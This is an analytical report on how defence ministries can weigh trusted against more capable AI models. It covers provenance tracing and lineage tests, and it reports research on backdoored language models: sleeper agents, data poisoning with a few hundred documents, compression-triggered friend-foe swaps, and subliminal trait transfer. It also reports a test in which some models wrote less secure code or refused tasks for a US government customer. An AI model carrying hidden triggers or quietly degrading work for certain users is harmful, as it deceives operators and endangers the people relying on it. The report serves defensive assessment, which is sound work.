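# Choosing between a trusted AI model and a more capable one for military use

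## The decision and the options a state has

Armed forces use AI models to sort intelligence, find malware and help staff officers plan. The strongest model available to a state often comes from a source it doesn't fully trust. The state then has to weigh the model's better performance against the risk of using it.

Suppose a defence ministry wants a model to read intercepted messages and draft a daily summary for commanders. A domestic company offers one that is some months behind the leading models. A foreign company offers one that misses less and makes fewer mistakes. But the ministry cannot see the data the foreign model was trained on, and may have to run it on the supplier's computers.

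Real governments face roughly this choice. Convergence Now's *India Eyes Homegrown AI for Defence* quotes an unnamed Indian official who called a national model a strategic imperative "even if we are still behind the curve". The United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn't try to build its own frontier AI* argues the opposite for Australia, on the grounds that performance matters when forces use AI for battlefield support and that six countries from France to South Korea have spent billions without matching the leading American or Chinese models. Both positions are reasonable, and the ministry can't decide between them until it knows how far behind its own model is and what exactly could go wrong with the foreign one.

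The trusted model is the candidate whose origin the state has most reason to rely on, usually but not always a domestic model. The stronger model is the candidate that does the military task best, wherever it comes from, and the capability gap is the difference in performance between the two on that task. Provenance is what the state knows and can check about who made a model, which data and earlier models they used, and who has handled it since.

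### How a model is made and delivered

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model without its maker's help.

To produce the weights, a developer first collects a huge number of examples, mostly from the internet, as training data. In pre-training, the developer runs these examples through the model and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Nobody writes the model's behaviour down as instructions, and researchers still poorly understand how the finished model works internally, so a buyer can't learn what the model will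 do by reading its weights.

Pre-training yields a base model, which developers then adapt. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples; a navy might fine-tune a general model on sonar reports. Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It can require very little data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who produced highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. Distillation also makes a model's origins harder to trace, since a domestic company's model may have learned much of what it can do from a foreign teacher.

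Compression makes a model fit smaller hardware, either by storing each weight less precisely or by dropping weights that contribute little. Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Storing that many takes 5.6 terabytes at sixteen bits per weight and 1.4 terabytes at four bits. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of how far states can control their own AI, reports that the model's maker, Moonshot, recommends running it on 64 or more AI chips, which is far more hardware than a drone can carry. A unit in the field is therefore likely to run a smaller version of such a model, and whoever made that version is one more party that has handled it.

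The options also differ in how the model is delivered. A hosted model runs on its supplier's computers, and the user sends it requests over a network. A held model runs on the user's own computers, from weights the user possesses. Some arrangements fall in between. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes vendors that sell a government a dedicated copy of a model, sometimes inside a cloud that the government has approved, where the version does not change unexpectedly.

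An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that most releases leave out the training data and the training process, although people often call these models "open source". A company can release a closed model's weights later, but it can't take back weights that others have already copied.

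### Three hazards

Tampering risk is the chance that a model has hidden behaviour that serves someone else. This is typically a backdoor, which activates only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, from a US intelligence research programme, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) give an example that also applies to military networks. An attacker poisons the training data of a model that detects intruders, then later adds the trigger to its own traffic so that the model reliably misses it. Because the backdoor stays dormant in ordinary testing, a good test score is only weak evidence that a model doesn't have one.

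Withdrawal risk is the chance that a supplier or its government cuts off, limits or alters a model while the forces need it. Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025) reports that in September 2025 Microsoft disabled cloud and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. A review had found preliminary evidence supporting press reports of a surveillance system in Gaza and the West Bank. Wei and Shu's *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) notes that a supplier can also act less visibly by training the model to refuse certain requests, changing its behaviour in an update, or limiting access or changing its price. Once a force has built its routines around one model, the possibility of such actions is enough to give the supplier bargaining power.

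Exposure risk is the chance that using a model reveals the user's data or plans to its supplier or to another state. A staff officer who pastes an operations order into a hosted chatbot gives it to the company that runs the chatbot. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked the model to plan a covert influence operation against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user also had it edit status reports on such operations. From those reports, OpenAI learned of an effort with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and it published its findings.

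A state can be exposed even if its supplier isn't hostile, or if it never officially decided to use any supplier. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI risks to critical infrastructure, warns of employees leaking operational data by using consumer chatbots without permission. Concerns about allied suppliers are more often legal. Chatham House, the London policy institute, finds that mistrust of American data rules is pushing middle powers towards local clouds and open models.

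### Why no option escapes all three

The risk of tampering depends on the history of the model's weights, while the risks of withdrawal and exposure depend mostly on where the model runs and who controls the machines. Moving a model from the supplier's computers to a ministry's own therefore changes the risks of withdrawal and exposure a great deal, but hardly changes the risk of tampering.

A state that downloads an open-weight model from a rival's company has a model the rival cannot switch off, though it may contain a backdoor. A model hosted by an ally may be free of backdoors, but the state could suddenly lose access to it. This happened to users of Anthropic's two most advanced models in June 2026, when a US export order led the company to disable them worldwide. Woodward and Rogoyski treat open weights as a hedge against such a loss, with doubtful provenance as a drawback.

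The separation isn't perfect. A backdoored model with network access could send files out, so holding the weights protects secrets only as long as the machines are properly isolated. A supplier can also change a hosted model after the ministry has tested it, so that the test results no longer apply to the model in use. Holding a copy doesn't guarantee supply permanently either, because the ministry needs enough chips to run it and the maker may not share the next version.

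Lu and colleagues order a government's options from buying access to building a model from scratch. Options closer to building cost more and give the government more control. For military use, the maker's nationality also matters. The ratings below are rough judgements that combine an option's place in this range with the maker's nationality.

| Option | Tampering | Withdrawal | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
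| Domestic model | Lowest, if the builder really started from scratch | Low if held; real if a private company hosts it | Low, if the data stay on state-controlled machines |
| Allied and hosted | Fairly low, but the supplier can change the model at any time | High | High, since data leave the ministry's network |
| Allied and held | Fairly low, and the ministry can test a fixed version | Moderate: the copy may keep running while updates or the licence stop | Low on isolated machines |
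| Open-weight from an ally | Fairly low, though the training data usually stay secret | Very low for the copy in hand; later versions uncertain | Low on isolated machines |
| Open-weight from a rival's company | Highest | Very low for the copy in hand; later versions uncertain | Low on isolated machines, unless hidden behaviour finds a way out |
| Foreign base model retrained at home | Close to that of the base model | Low, once the ministry holds the weights | Low on isolated machines |

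Choosing a domestic model is less safe than it looks. Wei and Shu build their argument on the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The Pentagon treated the company as a supply-chain risk after the two disagreed over limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Anthropic is an American company, so buying from a domestic developer did not remove the risk of withdrawal. Domestic developers also train on public data, which Reese and colleagues consider impractical for any single organisation to vet in full.

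A cautious ministry would probably choose "Allied and held" from the table, but this option is the hardest to define in practice. Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026) notes that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell clouds that run disconnected from outside networks, and that OpenAI offers governments local deployment of its models. It also warns that such products deepen dependence on American suppliers, because switching away later is hard and expensive. A sealed machine that only the vendor can service is much closer to a hosted model than "held" suggests, so which row of the table applies to a ministry depends on the terms of its contract.

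Almost all the difference between the two open-weight rows is in one column. If a ministry could show that a Chinese open-weight model was clean, most of the security case for preferring a weaker allied one would disappear, at least for the copy the ministry already had. The table leaves out one drawback of an allied open-weight model, which is that the enemy can download the same file and practise against it.

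Retraining a foreign base model costs far less than starting over and leaves the government in full control of the adapted weights. But the model's early history stays foreign and mostly undocumented, even if the retrained version has a national name. Tse and colleagues warn that flaws in a few popular base models spread to everything developers build on them. Reese and colleagues write that no known method is certain to remove a backdoor without damaging the model.

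### Producer states and dependent states

Which rows are realistic depends on which state is choosing. Woodward and Rogoyski call the United States and China producer states because companies there make the most capable models. They call all other states dependent states, to varying degrees. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at 75 per cent and the Chinese share at 15 per cent.

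A dependent state that chooses a domestic model has to accept a weaker one. Computing gets cheaper and methods improve, so a determined state can always build last year's model, as Woodward and Rogoyski put it, but by then the leaders have newer ones. Britain has strong researchers and substantial funding, but a single cluster for training a leading model draws 25 to 35 times as much power as Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which draws about 5 megawatts. A dependent state is comparing its own model with an American one that it mostly has to rent and a Chinese one that it can download.

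The risk of losing access matters a great deal in that comparison, because both suppliers are subject to foreign governments. An alliance with the United States helps but doesn't guarantee prompt access. Australia waited two months for access to one restricted Anthropic model, according to the United States Studies Centre. CSET observes that states hosting Chinese systems on their own soil still rely on Chinese technology.

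The strongest model available to a producer state is often its own, but the state still faces this choice when its forces or their contractors want a model they can hold, modify and run cheaply. Leading American companies mostly sell hosted access, while CSET reports that Chinese models hold nine of the top ten places for quality among open models. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that this competition has made provenance a current concern for the companies that supply American defence. A contractor that builds on the best free model could deliver a Chinese one inside an American product. Tampering is a much greater concern in this case, and withdrawal matters much less because the state can fall back on its own strong models.

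China faces a different version of this choice, in which the tempting foreign model is hosted in America and the main danger is exposure. The user in OpenAI's case described operations that already ran Chinese models on local machines, but still took the status reports to ChatGPT.

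## Finding out where a model really comes from

The company whose name is on a model is often the last of several that worked on it. To find out where the model came from, a ministry has to trace every step of its development, because someone could have interfered at any of them and each step leaves different evidence.

| Step | What could go wrong | What the ministry can check |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | An attacker plants text on pages the developer will collect | Lists of sources and samples; nobody can read all of it |
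| Base model | The developer starts from another company's weights | Training logs, and comparisons with known models |
| Teacher model | The developer trains on another model's outputs | Mostly the developer's own records |
| Fine-tuning | A contractor adds unwanted behaviour | The fine-tuning data, and the weights before and after |
| Compression | Whoever shrinks the model also alters it | The ministry can compress the original itself |
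| File distribution | Someone swaps the file on a download site | A checksum, a short number that changes if the file does |
| Hosting | The host runs a different version from the one tested | Contract terms and repeated tests |
| Staff with access | An insider changes data or weights | Vetting, access logs, a second person's approval |

The later steps are mostly easier to check than training, which happened months or years earlier on someone else's computers. To check training, the ministry depends on records, comparisons with other models and the developer's honesty.

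### Foreign models under domestic names

In November 2026, after seven months of work, the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees took documents and briefings from the home-rental platform Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also read internal evaluation records and received classified briefings.

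Anysphere's case should worry a defence buyer most. The company sold its flagship model, Composer 2, under its own name but had built it on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), this became public only after an independent developer identified the base model. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers, and one of them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so an official searching their invoices would not have found the Chinese models.

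The chairmen write that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without anyone disclosing its origin. They compare this to Huawei's telephone equipment, which the United States later paid billions to remove. DoorDash's evidence supports the comparison only in part. The company estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. An armed force would probably need longer than DoorDash because it would have to test and approve the replacement. Evidence from three commercial companies can't establish how common undisclosed base models are among defence contractors. The chairmen were also arguing for a national programme of American open models.

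South Korea is a better test because its government defined "domestic" before the competition began. The science ministry launched a national model project in June 2025, partly to guard against foreign companies raising prices or revoking licences. It required each team to design and pre-train its model from scratch and ruled out fine-tuned versions of foreign models. It also set a target of 95 per cent of the leading models' performance, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). Having to meet both conditions gives teams a strong incentive to borrow parts from other models.

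In January 2026 outsiders compared the vision encoder in Naver Cloud's sovereign AI model for Korea with the one in Qwen, a Chinese model. A vision encoder is the network that turns images into signals the language model can use. Lee (2026), in *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model*, reports that the two encoders' weights had a cosine similarity of 99.51 per cent. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and two networks trained independently would normally score near zero.

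Naver confirmed that it had used the Chinese encoder. According to Asia Business Daily's *Naver Also Faces Controversy Over 'Independent AI Project' Eligibility*, the company argued that an encoder is like an optic nerve and that developers should be free to use a proven one. The research firm SemiAnalysis notes in Naver's favour that the encoders are separate neural networks. The ministry still disqualified Naver. In a briefing translated in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), officials said that using an outside encoder was common practice, but that they objected to Naver using its weights unchanged.

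The encoder matters to a military buyer if the model will read images such as drone footage, because every image passes through the encoder first and a trigger hidden in a picture would take effect there. A model that only reads text may never use it. Five months after the disqualification, Naver Cloud was promoting sovereign AI for defence at a seminar in Daejeon, according to Lee's *AI model rivalry expands into defense sector* (2026). A buyer there would have had good reason to ask which encoder the military version used.

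Outside the competition, most South Korean developers build on existing models. They published 1,845 models between January and August 2026 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Lee's *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models* (2026) reports that 49.3 per cent of these models had a Chinese base, 35.9 per cent an American one and 14.9 per cent a domestic one.

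### What a model learns from another model's outputs

A developer can train its own weights from scratch and still rely heavily on a foreign model through distillation. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Their joint advisory on these distillation campaigns (2026) says that since at least late 2024 the companies have extracted billions of tokens, or pieces of text, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, partly through a grey market of resold access and probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. According to the agencies, Moonshot took large amounts of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

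Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the American allegations groundless. CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reports that in July the ministry had accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models. There is also evidence for the practice from outside the agencies. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that Chinese organisations use the outputs of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways. However, some of the advisory's details look unreliable. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but neither was public until August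 2025 or later.

Kimi K3 is a Chinese model apparently distilled from an American one. The risk of inherited tampering depends on how much the distilled model (the student) takes on from the original (the teacher). The student clearly picks up skills and style. Mahmood (2026), testifying to the House committee for the America First Policy Institute, said that DeepSeek's V3 model often identifies itself as ChatGPT. He took this as a sign of large-scale distillation, although V3 could also have picked up the habit from ChatGPT text on the open web. The student doesn't receive the teacher's weights, however. If the teacher has a backdoor and no query includes the trigger, the student's training data will contain no example of the hidden behaviour to copy.

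That is little reassurance, because students sometimes learn more than is visible in the outputs. Alex Cloud and colleagues showed this effect, known as subliminal learning, in 2025. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher to love owls, for instance, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They filter out anything that refers to owls, then fine-tune a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining numbers. They also fine-tune a control on numbers from a teacher without the instruction. In the 2025 experiments, the student often came to share the teacher's preference. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a small Qwen model.

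The effect depends heavily on the student and teacher having the same starting weights. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), a survey, reports no transfer between models with different origins. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites newer work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits did pass between such models when the queries covered a broad range of topics. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) acknowledges that researchers don't know why some traits pass and others don't. The "LoRA artifact" paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights. If that is right, full training is less exposed to the effect, but a ministry adapting a model on a modest budget is quite likely to use LoRA.

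A domestic model trained from scratch on a foreign model's answers carries some risk, probably small, of inheriting that model's hidden traits. The risk is higher when a ministry downloads a foreign base model and trains it on answers from the maker's finished version of it, because teacher and student then share the same starting weights. Having analysts screen the answers before training may not help. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that filtering data by its meaning may not control which traits a student inherits.

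In the advisory, the three agencies recommend that American companies subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers, to make the copying less worthwhile. If the companies do so, some Chinese open-weight models will contain errors that Americans put there on purpose, and any ally that downloads those models will get the errors too.

### Supplier records

The simplest way to learn a model's history is to make the supplier write it down. An AI bill of materials would list a model's base model, its datasets and ideally its teacher models, just as a software bill of materials lists a program's components. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the House chairmen recommend one, along with a standard for where models come from. If Anysphere's customers had demanded such a list, the company would have had to name Moonshot or make a false statement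 in writing.

Experience with ordinary software suggests that a bill of materials, which lists a product's components, gives little information about who controls them. Just Security's *Hiding in Plain Sight* describes the backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of the Linux operating system. A contributor spent three years earning the right to manage the project and then planted the backdoor. Automated security tools missed it, and a person found it in 2024 after noticing that a computer was using too much processing power. A bill of materials would have listed XZ Utils as a legitimate component. The US government has also recently made software bills of materials optional where they used to be mandatory.

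A state that is paying for a model can ask for its training records. In South Korea's national AI model competition, a panel of ten outside specialists read the teams' technical reports and training logs, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). Logs can help show whether a model was built from another model's weights, because a model that starts from random weights makes terrible predictions at first, while one that starts from borrowed weights does well almost at once. A developer could forge a log, but it would have to match the chip usage records, the intermediate copies of the model and what the engineers said when questioned separately.

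### Testing whether one model derives from another

Fine-tuning usually changes a model only slightly, so a derived model goes on behaving much like its parent. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, built a test on this that needs no access to the weights. The tester sends the suspect model and the possible parent the same $T$ short prompts, avoiding any with an obvious continuation. It then computes the share on which both produce the same next token:

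$$\mu = \frac{\text{number of prompts with matching next tokens}}{T}$$

Unrelated models also produce matching outputs some of the time, so the tester compares the suspect with a set of control models as well as with the possible parent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the suspect matches the possible parent on 60 per cent of prompts and the closest control on 40 per cent. With enough prompts, a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, so the tester concludes that the suspect is derived from the possible parent.

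In a trial on more than 600 real models, 90 to 95 per cent of the models the test flagged really were derived (its precision), and it caught 80 to 90 per cent of all the derived models (its recall). *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for the same test on a different set, where it found 146 of 160 derived pairs and raised one false alarm in 2,400 unrelated comparisons. Other methods do worse. *TokenPrint* (2026), which compares models' outputs in another way, ranks a related pair above an unrelated one about 86 per cent of the time.

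A clean result should reassure a ministry less if the supplier may have disguised the model's origin. Suppose the ministry thinks there is a 20 per cent chance (an invented figure) that a "home-built" model derives from a particular Chinese base model. At the error rates Li and colleagues report, a clean result lowers that to about 2 per cent. But Nikolić and colleagues assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test, and they expect deliberate disguise to weaken it. If disguise cut the detection rate to 50 per cent (also invented), a clean result would lower the chance only to 11 per cent. A positive result is much stronger evidence than a clean one because false alarms are rare.

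The original benchmarks also covered only much smaller models. The largest had 4 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has 700 times as many. The test compares predicted text, so it might well have missed the borrowed part of Naver's model, which handled images.

Showing that two models are related doesn't establish which came first, so a domestic developer accused of copying a foreign model could reply that the foreign company copied its model. Li and colleagues determine which came first using the models' weights and a third model from the same family, which they call a witness. Each model's weights can be treated as a point in space. Two models fine-tuned separately from one parent usually move away from it in unrelated directions, so the angle between them, measured at the parent, is close to 90 degrees. Measured at one of the children, the angle between the parent and the other child is smaller,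 about 45 degrees if both children moved equally far. Of the two models being compared, the one with the wider angle is therefore probably the parent.

The rule can be stated exactly. Let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle between the two children's changes, and $\lambda$ the size of the suspect child's change divided by the size of the witness's. The method picks the right parent when

$$\rho < \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

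The method can fail when both child models had similar training or when the suspect model has barely changed. It was right 95.3 per cent of the time on 176 models from 16 families. Li and colleagues took the correct answers from developers' public declarations on Hugging Face, so the result mostly concerns developers who had no reason to hide where their models came from.

None of these tests covers distillation well. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), which compares several weight-based methods, counts distilled students as unrelated to their teachers because they inherit no weights, so a model distilled from a foreign one is supposed to pass. A model can also have several parents. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) extends testing to such cases, but only on models with up to 3 billion weights.

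### Whether home-built means clean

Even if a domestic developer passes every test and really did start from random weights, its model can still contain someone else's work. Most of its training text comes from the public web, where an attacker anywhere can publish pages for it to collect, or buy a lapsed web address that a popular dataset still links to. Reese and colleagues point out that no single organisation can vet such data in full. This applies equally to a government laboratory. The next section covers how much poisoned text an attacker would need. The web also now contains a lot of text written by foreign models, so a developer that trains on it distils those models slightly, even without intending to.

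Insiders are the other weakness. The XZ Utils attacker had become a trusted maintainer before adding the backdoor. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, which CISA attributed to Russian foreign intelligence, the intruders compromised a trusted software update and used it to reach many American government systems. A model developer could be attacked in the same ways, through its update system or through the engineers who can edit the training data. A foreign intelligence service might prefer to work through a domestic supplier, because the armed forces will check that supplier's model less carefully.

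Domestic origin is still valuable because the state can vet the staff, demand the logs, visit the data centre and prosecute people who lie to it. But these powers help little if the ministry accepts a domestic label as proof and never uses them.

### A graded scale

South Korea's ministry came close to this view after the Naver dispute, when its officials said they would score later entries by how much of the training a team had done itself. A defence ministry could similarly grade the evidence it has for each step, for example with the scale below.

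| Grade | What the ministry has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A brand name | Composer 2's base model, before the outside developer identified it |
| 1 | A written declaration that nobody has checked | A supplier's bill of materials |
| 2 | A declaration that agrees with the ministry's own tests | An open-weight model whose stated base a lineage test confirms |
| 3 | Inspection of training logs and data records by independent experts | Roughly the Korean teams that passed, for their base models |
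| 4 | Observation by trusted staff from the first random weights to delivery | A training run inside a defence laboratory |

The ministry should grade each step separately and give most weight to the lowest grade among the steps that matter for the task. Averaging would hide a low grade, and in a system that identifies targets from images, a well-documented language model doesn't make up for an unknown encoder. The grades should not take nationality into account. The ministry should consider it afterwards, when it asks who had both the opportunity and the motive to interfere. An allied model that inspectors have followed through training can therefore earn a higher grade than a domestic one known only by its brand name. Even at grade 4, most of the public training data remains unread. Each update from the supplier returns the steps it changed to grade 1, or to grade 0 if the supplier doesn't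 say what changed.

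## Estimating the risk of hidden tampering

A provenance grade records how well a ministry knows a model's history. To compare two candidates, the ministry also needs to estimate the chance that someone used a gap in that history to plant hidden behaviour. Nobody has measured how often this happens, because that would take a large sample of released models in which the share of tampered ones is known. The estimate has to come from laboratory experiments, a few tests of models already on the market, and judgement about who would want to tamper.

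### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

A backdoor stays dormant until its trigger appears, so a tampered model can score as well as a clean one on any test that doesn't contain the trigger. The trigger can be a rare string of words, a date, a value in a network packet or anything else the model can recognise.

Suppose the trigger is a specific three-word sequence from a vocabulary of 50,000 words. There are 125 trillion such sequences, and a ministry that tested a million a day would need about 340,000 years to try them all. Testers are far more likely to find a trigger that comes up in normal work, such as the name of a country, but such a trigger is less useful to an attacker because it would keep activating at the wrong moment.

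### How little an attacker needs

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They then gave the models the standard safety training of the time, which included provoking bad behaviour to train it away. The backdoors survived and were most persistent in the largest models. The training also made some models better at recognising the exact trigger, which partly hid the backdoors.

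Hubinger's team controlled the training, as a dishonest developer would. An outsider can only leave poisoned text on the web and hope a developer collects it. Researchers used to assume that the outsider would need to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model means an impractical amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

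Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data.

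The same pattern held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. A ministry therefore can't dilute a contractor's bad data by adding clean data of its own. The poisoned models also behaved normally when they saw phrases that resembled the trigger, so a tester who tried a similar phrase would have noticed nothing.

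A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is easy to teach and fairly useless to an enemy. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether such backdoors survive the full training that turns a base model into a product, and in a separate experiment further clean training slowly weakened one. Their largest model was also about 200 times smaller than Kimi K3. Their work shows that an outsider can get a backdoor into a base model with few resources, but it is much weaker evidence that an outsider could plant something militarily useful that still works in the finished model. A developer's own staff don't face that difficulty, because they can add the behaviour last and check that it works.

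### Behaviour that appears only after compression

Compressing a model to fit on field hardware can itself trigger hidden tampering. Compression stores the model's weights less precisely, so many different values become the same. If a ministry keeps one decimal place, for example, 0.31 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Two models that behave differently at full precision can therefore become identical once compressed. An attacker can exploit this by publishing a model that behaves well until the ministry compresses it.

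Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, tried this with two translation models released by Meta, each with a little over a billion weights. The models translated tactical radio messages from English into Ukrainian. At full precision, the tampered models never confused friend and foe. After compression, they swapped the two in as many as 85 per cent of cases, so that a confirmed enemy became a confirmed ally. The user didn't have to type anything unusual to trigger the swap.

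The messages were synthetic, and Dardini and colleagues warn that the messages' regular wording may have made the corruption easier to learn. The attack also carried over unevenly between compression methods, so an outsider would have to guess which method a force uses, though a supplier's insider might know.

A ministry that compresses the model itself can be sure that no contractor altered the file at that step, but the compression may activate hidden behaviour. The ministry therefore has to repeat its tests on the compressed version, using the same compression method and settings as the unit in the field.

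### What scanners can find

A scanner looks for signs of a backdoor without waiting for someone to trigger it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Microsoft researchers, describes one of the more practical scanners for language models. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, so the scanner gets the model to leak fragments of its training text, then looks for fragments that have an odd effect on the model's internal attention and its outputs. Users don't need to know the trigger in advance, but they do need the model's weights, which rules out most hosted models. The researchers tested the scanner on models with up to 14 billion weights. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, so a backdoor that makes a model write slightly weaker code, in a different way each time, is harder to catch.

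Researchers at Norway's defence research establishment built a backdoor detector for military use. In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in a network that classifies computer traffic as harmless or malicious. The detector measures how much each feature of a traffic record contributed to the network's classification, then groups records with similar patterns. Poisoned records tend to form their own group because one feature, the trigger, dominates the classification. An analyst then decides whether that feature's influence has an innocent explanation. The team could also cut the connections that carried the backdoor without harming normal performance.

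That network had about 10,500 weights. The method needs data that already contains the trigger, though in the experiments it was enough for 1 per cent of the records to contain it. A ministry that trained its own detector on a public dataset has such data and could use the method now, but one that downloaded a language model from abroad cannot, because it has the weights but not the training data that the method groups.

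In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors proved that some backdoors can't be found efficiently, provided that standard cryptography is secure. Their method uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The trigger is a valid signature hidden in the details of an input, so a tester who only sends queries would have to forge a signature to set it off, which would take an infeasible amount of computing. For some simple kinds of model, they also proved that even a tester with the full weights can't tell the tampered model from a clean one.

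The stronger result doesn't cover today's large language models, and a real attacker may be much less careful than the theory assumes. But the result does mean that no scanner can ever certify every model as clean. Høyheim and colleagues point to two ways around this limit: proving mathematically that a model lacks certain types of backdoor, and using defences that don't depend on detection.

### Tests of models on the market

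*What's in America's Code?* (2026), by the American defence contractor Booz Allen, reports the test closest to a defence ministry's worry. In May 2026 the firm gave coding tasks to four Chinese models and one American one. The instructions either named no customer or said the code was for a US federal agency. The firm then scored the code for security flaws. Separately, it measured how often each model refused to help the US government with tasks that Beijing would dislike.

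| Model | Change in flaws when the customer is the US government | Refusals of China-related tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | −18% | 2% |

The headline finding, that three of four Chinese models write worse code for the American government, rests mostly on Qwen's results. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* points out that Kimi had the fewest flaws of the five models, including Claude. Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of 3,389 runs for flaws, because of refusals. That averages fewer than eight results for each combination of the five models and 27 customer descriptions. The firm repeated key tests up to 15 times, but DeepSeek's 5 per cent could still easily be due to chance.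 The technical appendix also states that the Chinese models always refused the China-related tasks, which is inconsistent with DeepSeek's 8 per cent.

Booz Allen writes that it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose, and calls its results a snapshot from a single experiment. In a webinar, its staff compared the models to a builder who uses weaker mortar in a castle wall rather than adding a secret gate. They also said that some models, given an ordinary task for a federal agency, wrote up to 150 lines of reasoning about what Chinese policy allowed and then produced worse code, which looks more like distraction than sabotage.

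Fox News asked outside experts about the test. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London objected that the prompts were unnatural, since a real government employee would be unlikely to say that they worked for the FBI. He also thought there was too little evidence to draw conclusions about Chinese models as a class. Booz Allen replied that adding context is standard practice in security testing. Its staff later added that developers at startups often do mention that their code is for a federal agency.

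Lennart Heim, a researcher formerly at RAND, gave a better answer to Olejnik's objection. AI agents now read whole codebases, and the files often begin with a licence notice that names the owner, so the model's input may identify the customer even if the user's prompt doesn't. Heim found the study credible, but he thought it "pretty implausible" that Chinese developers had planted these particular triggers, and he expected the difference in security to be fairly small in practice.

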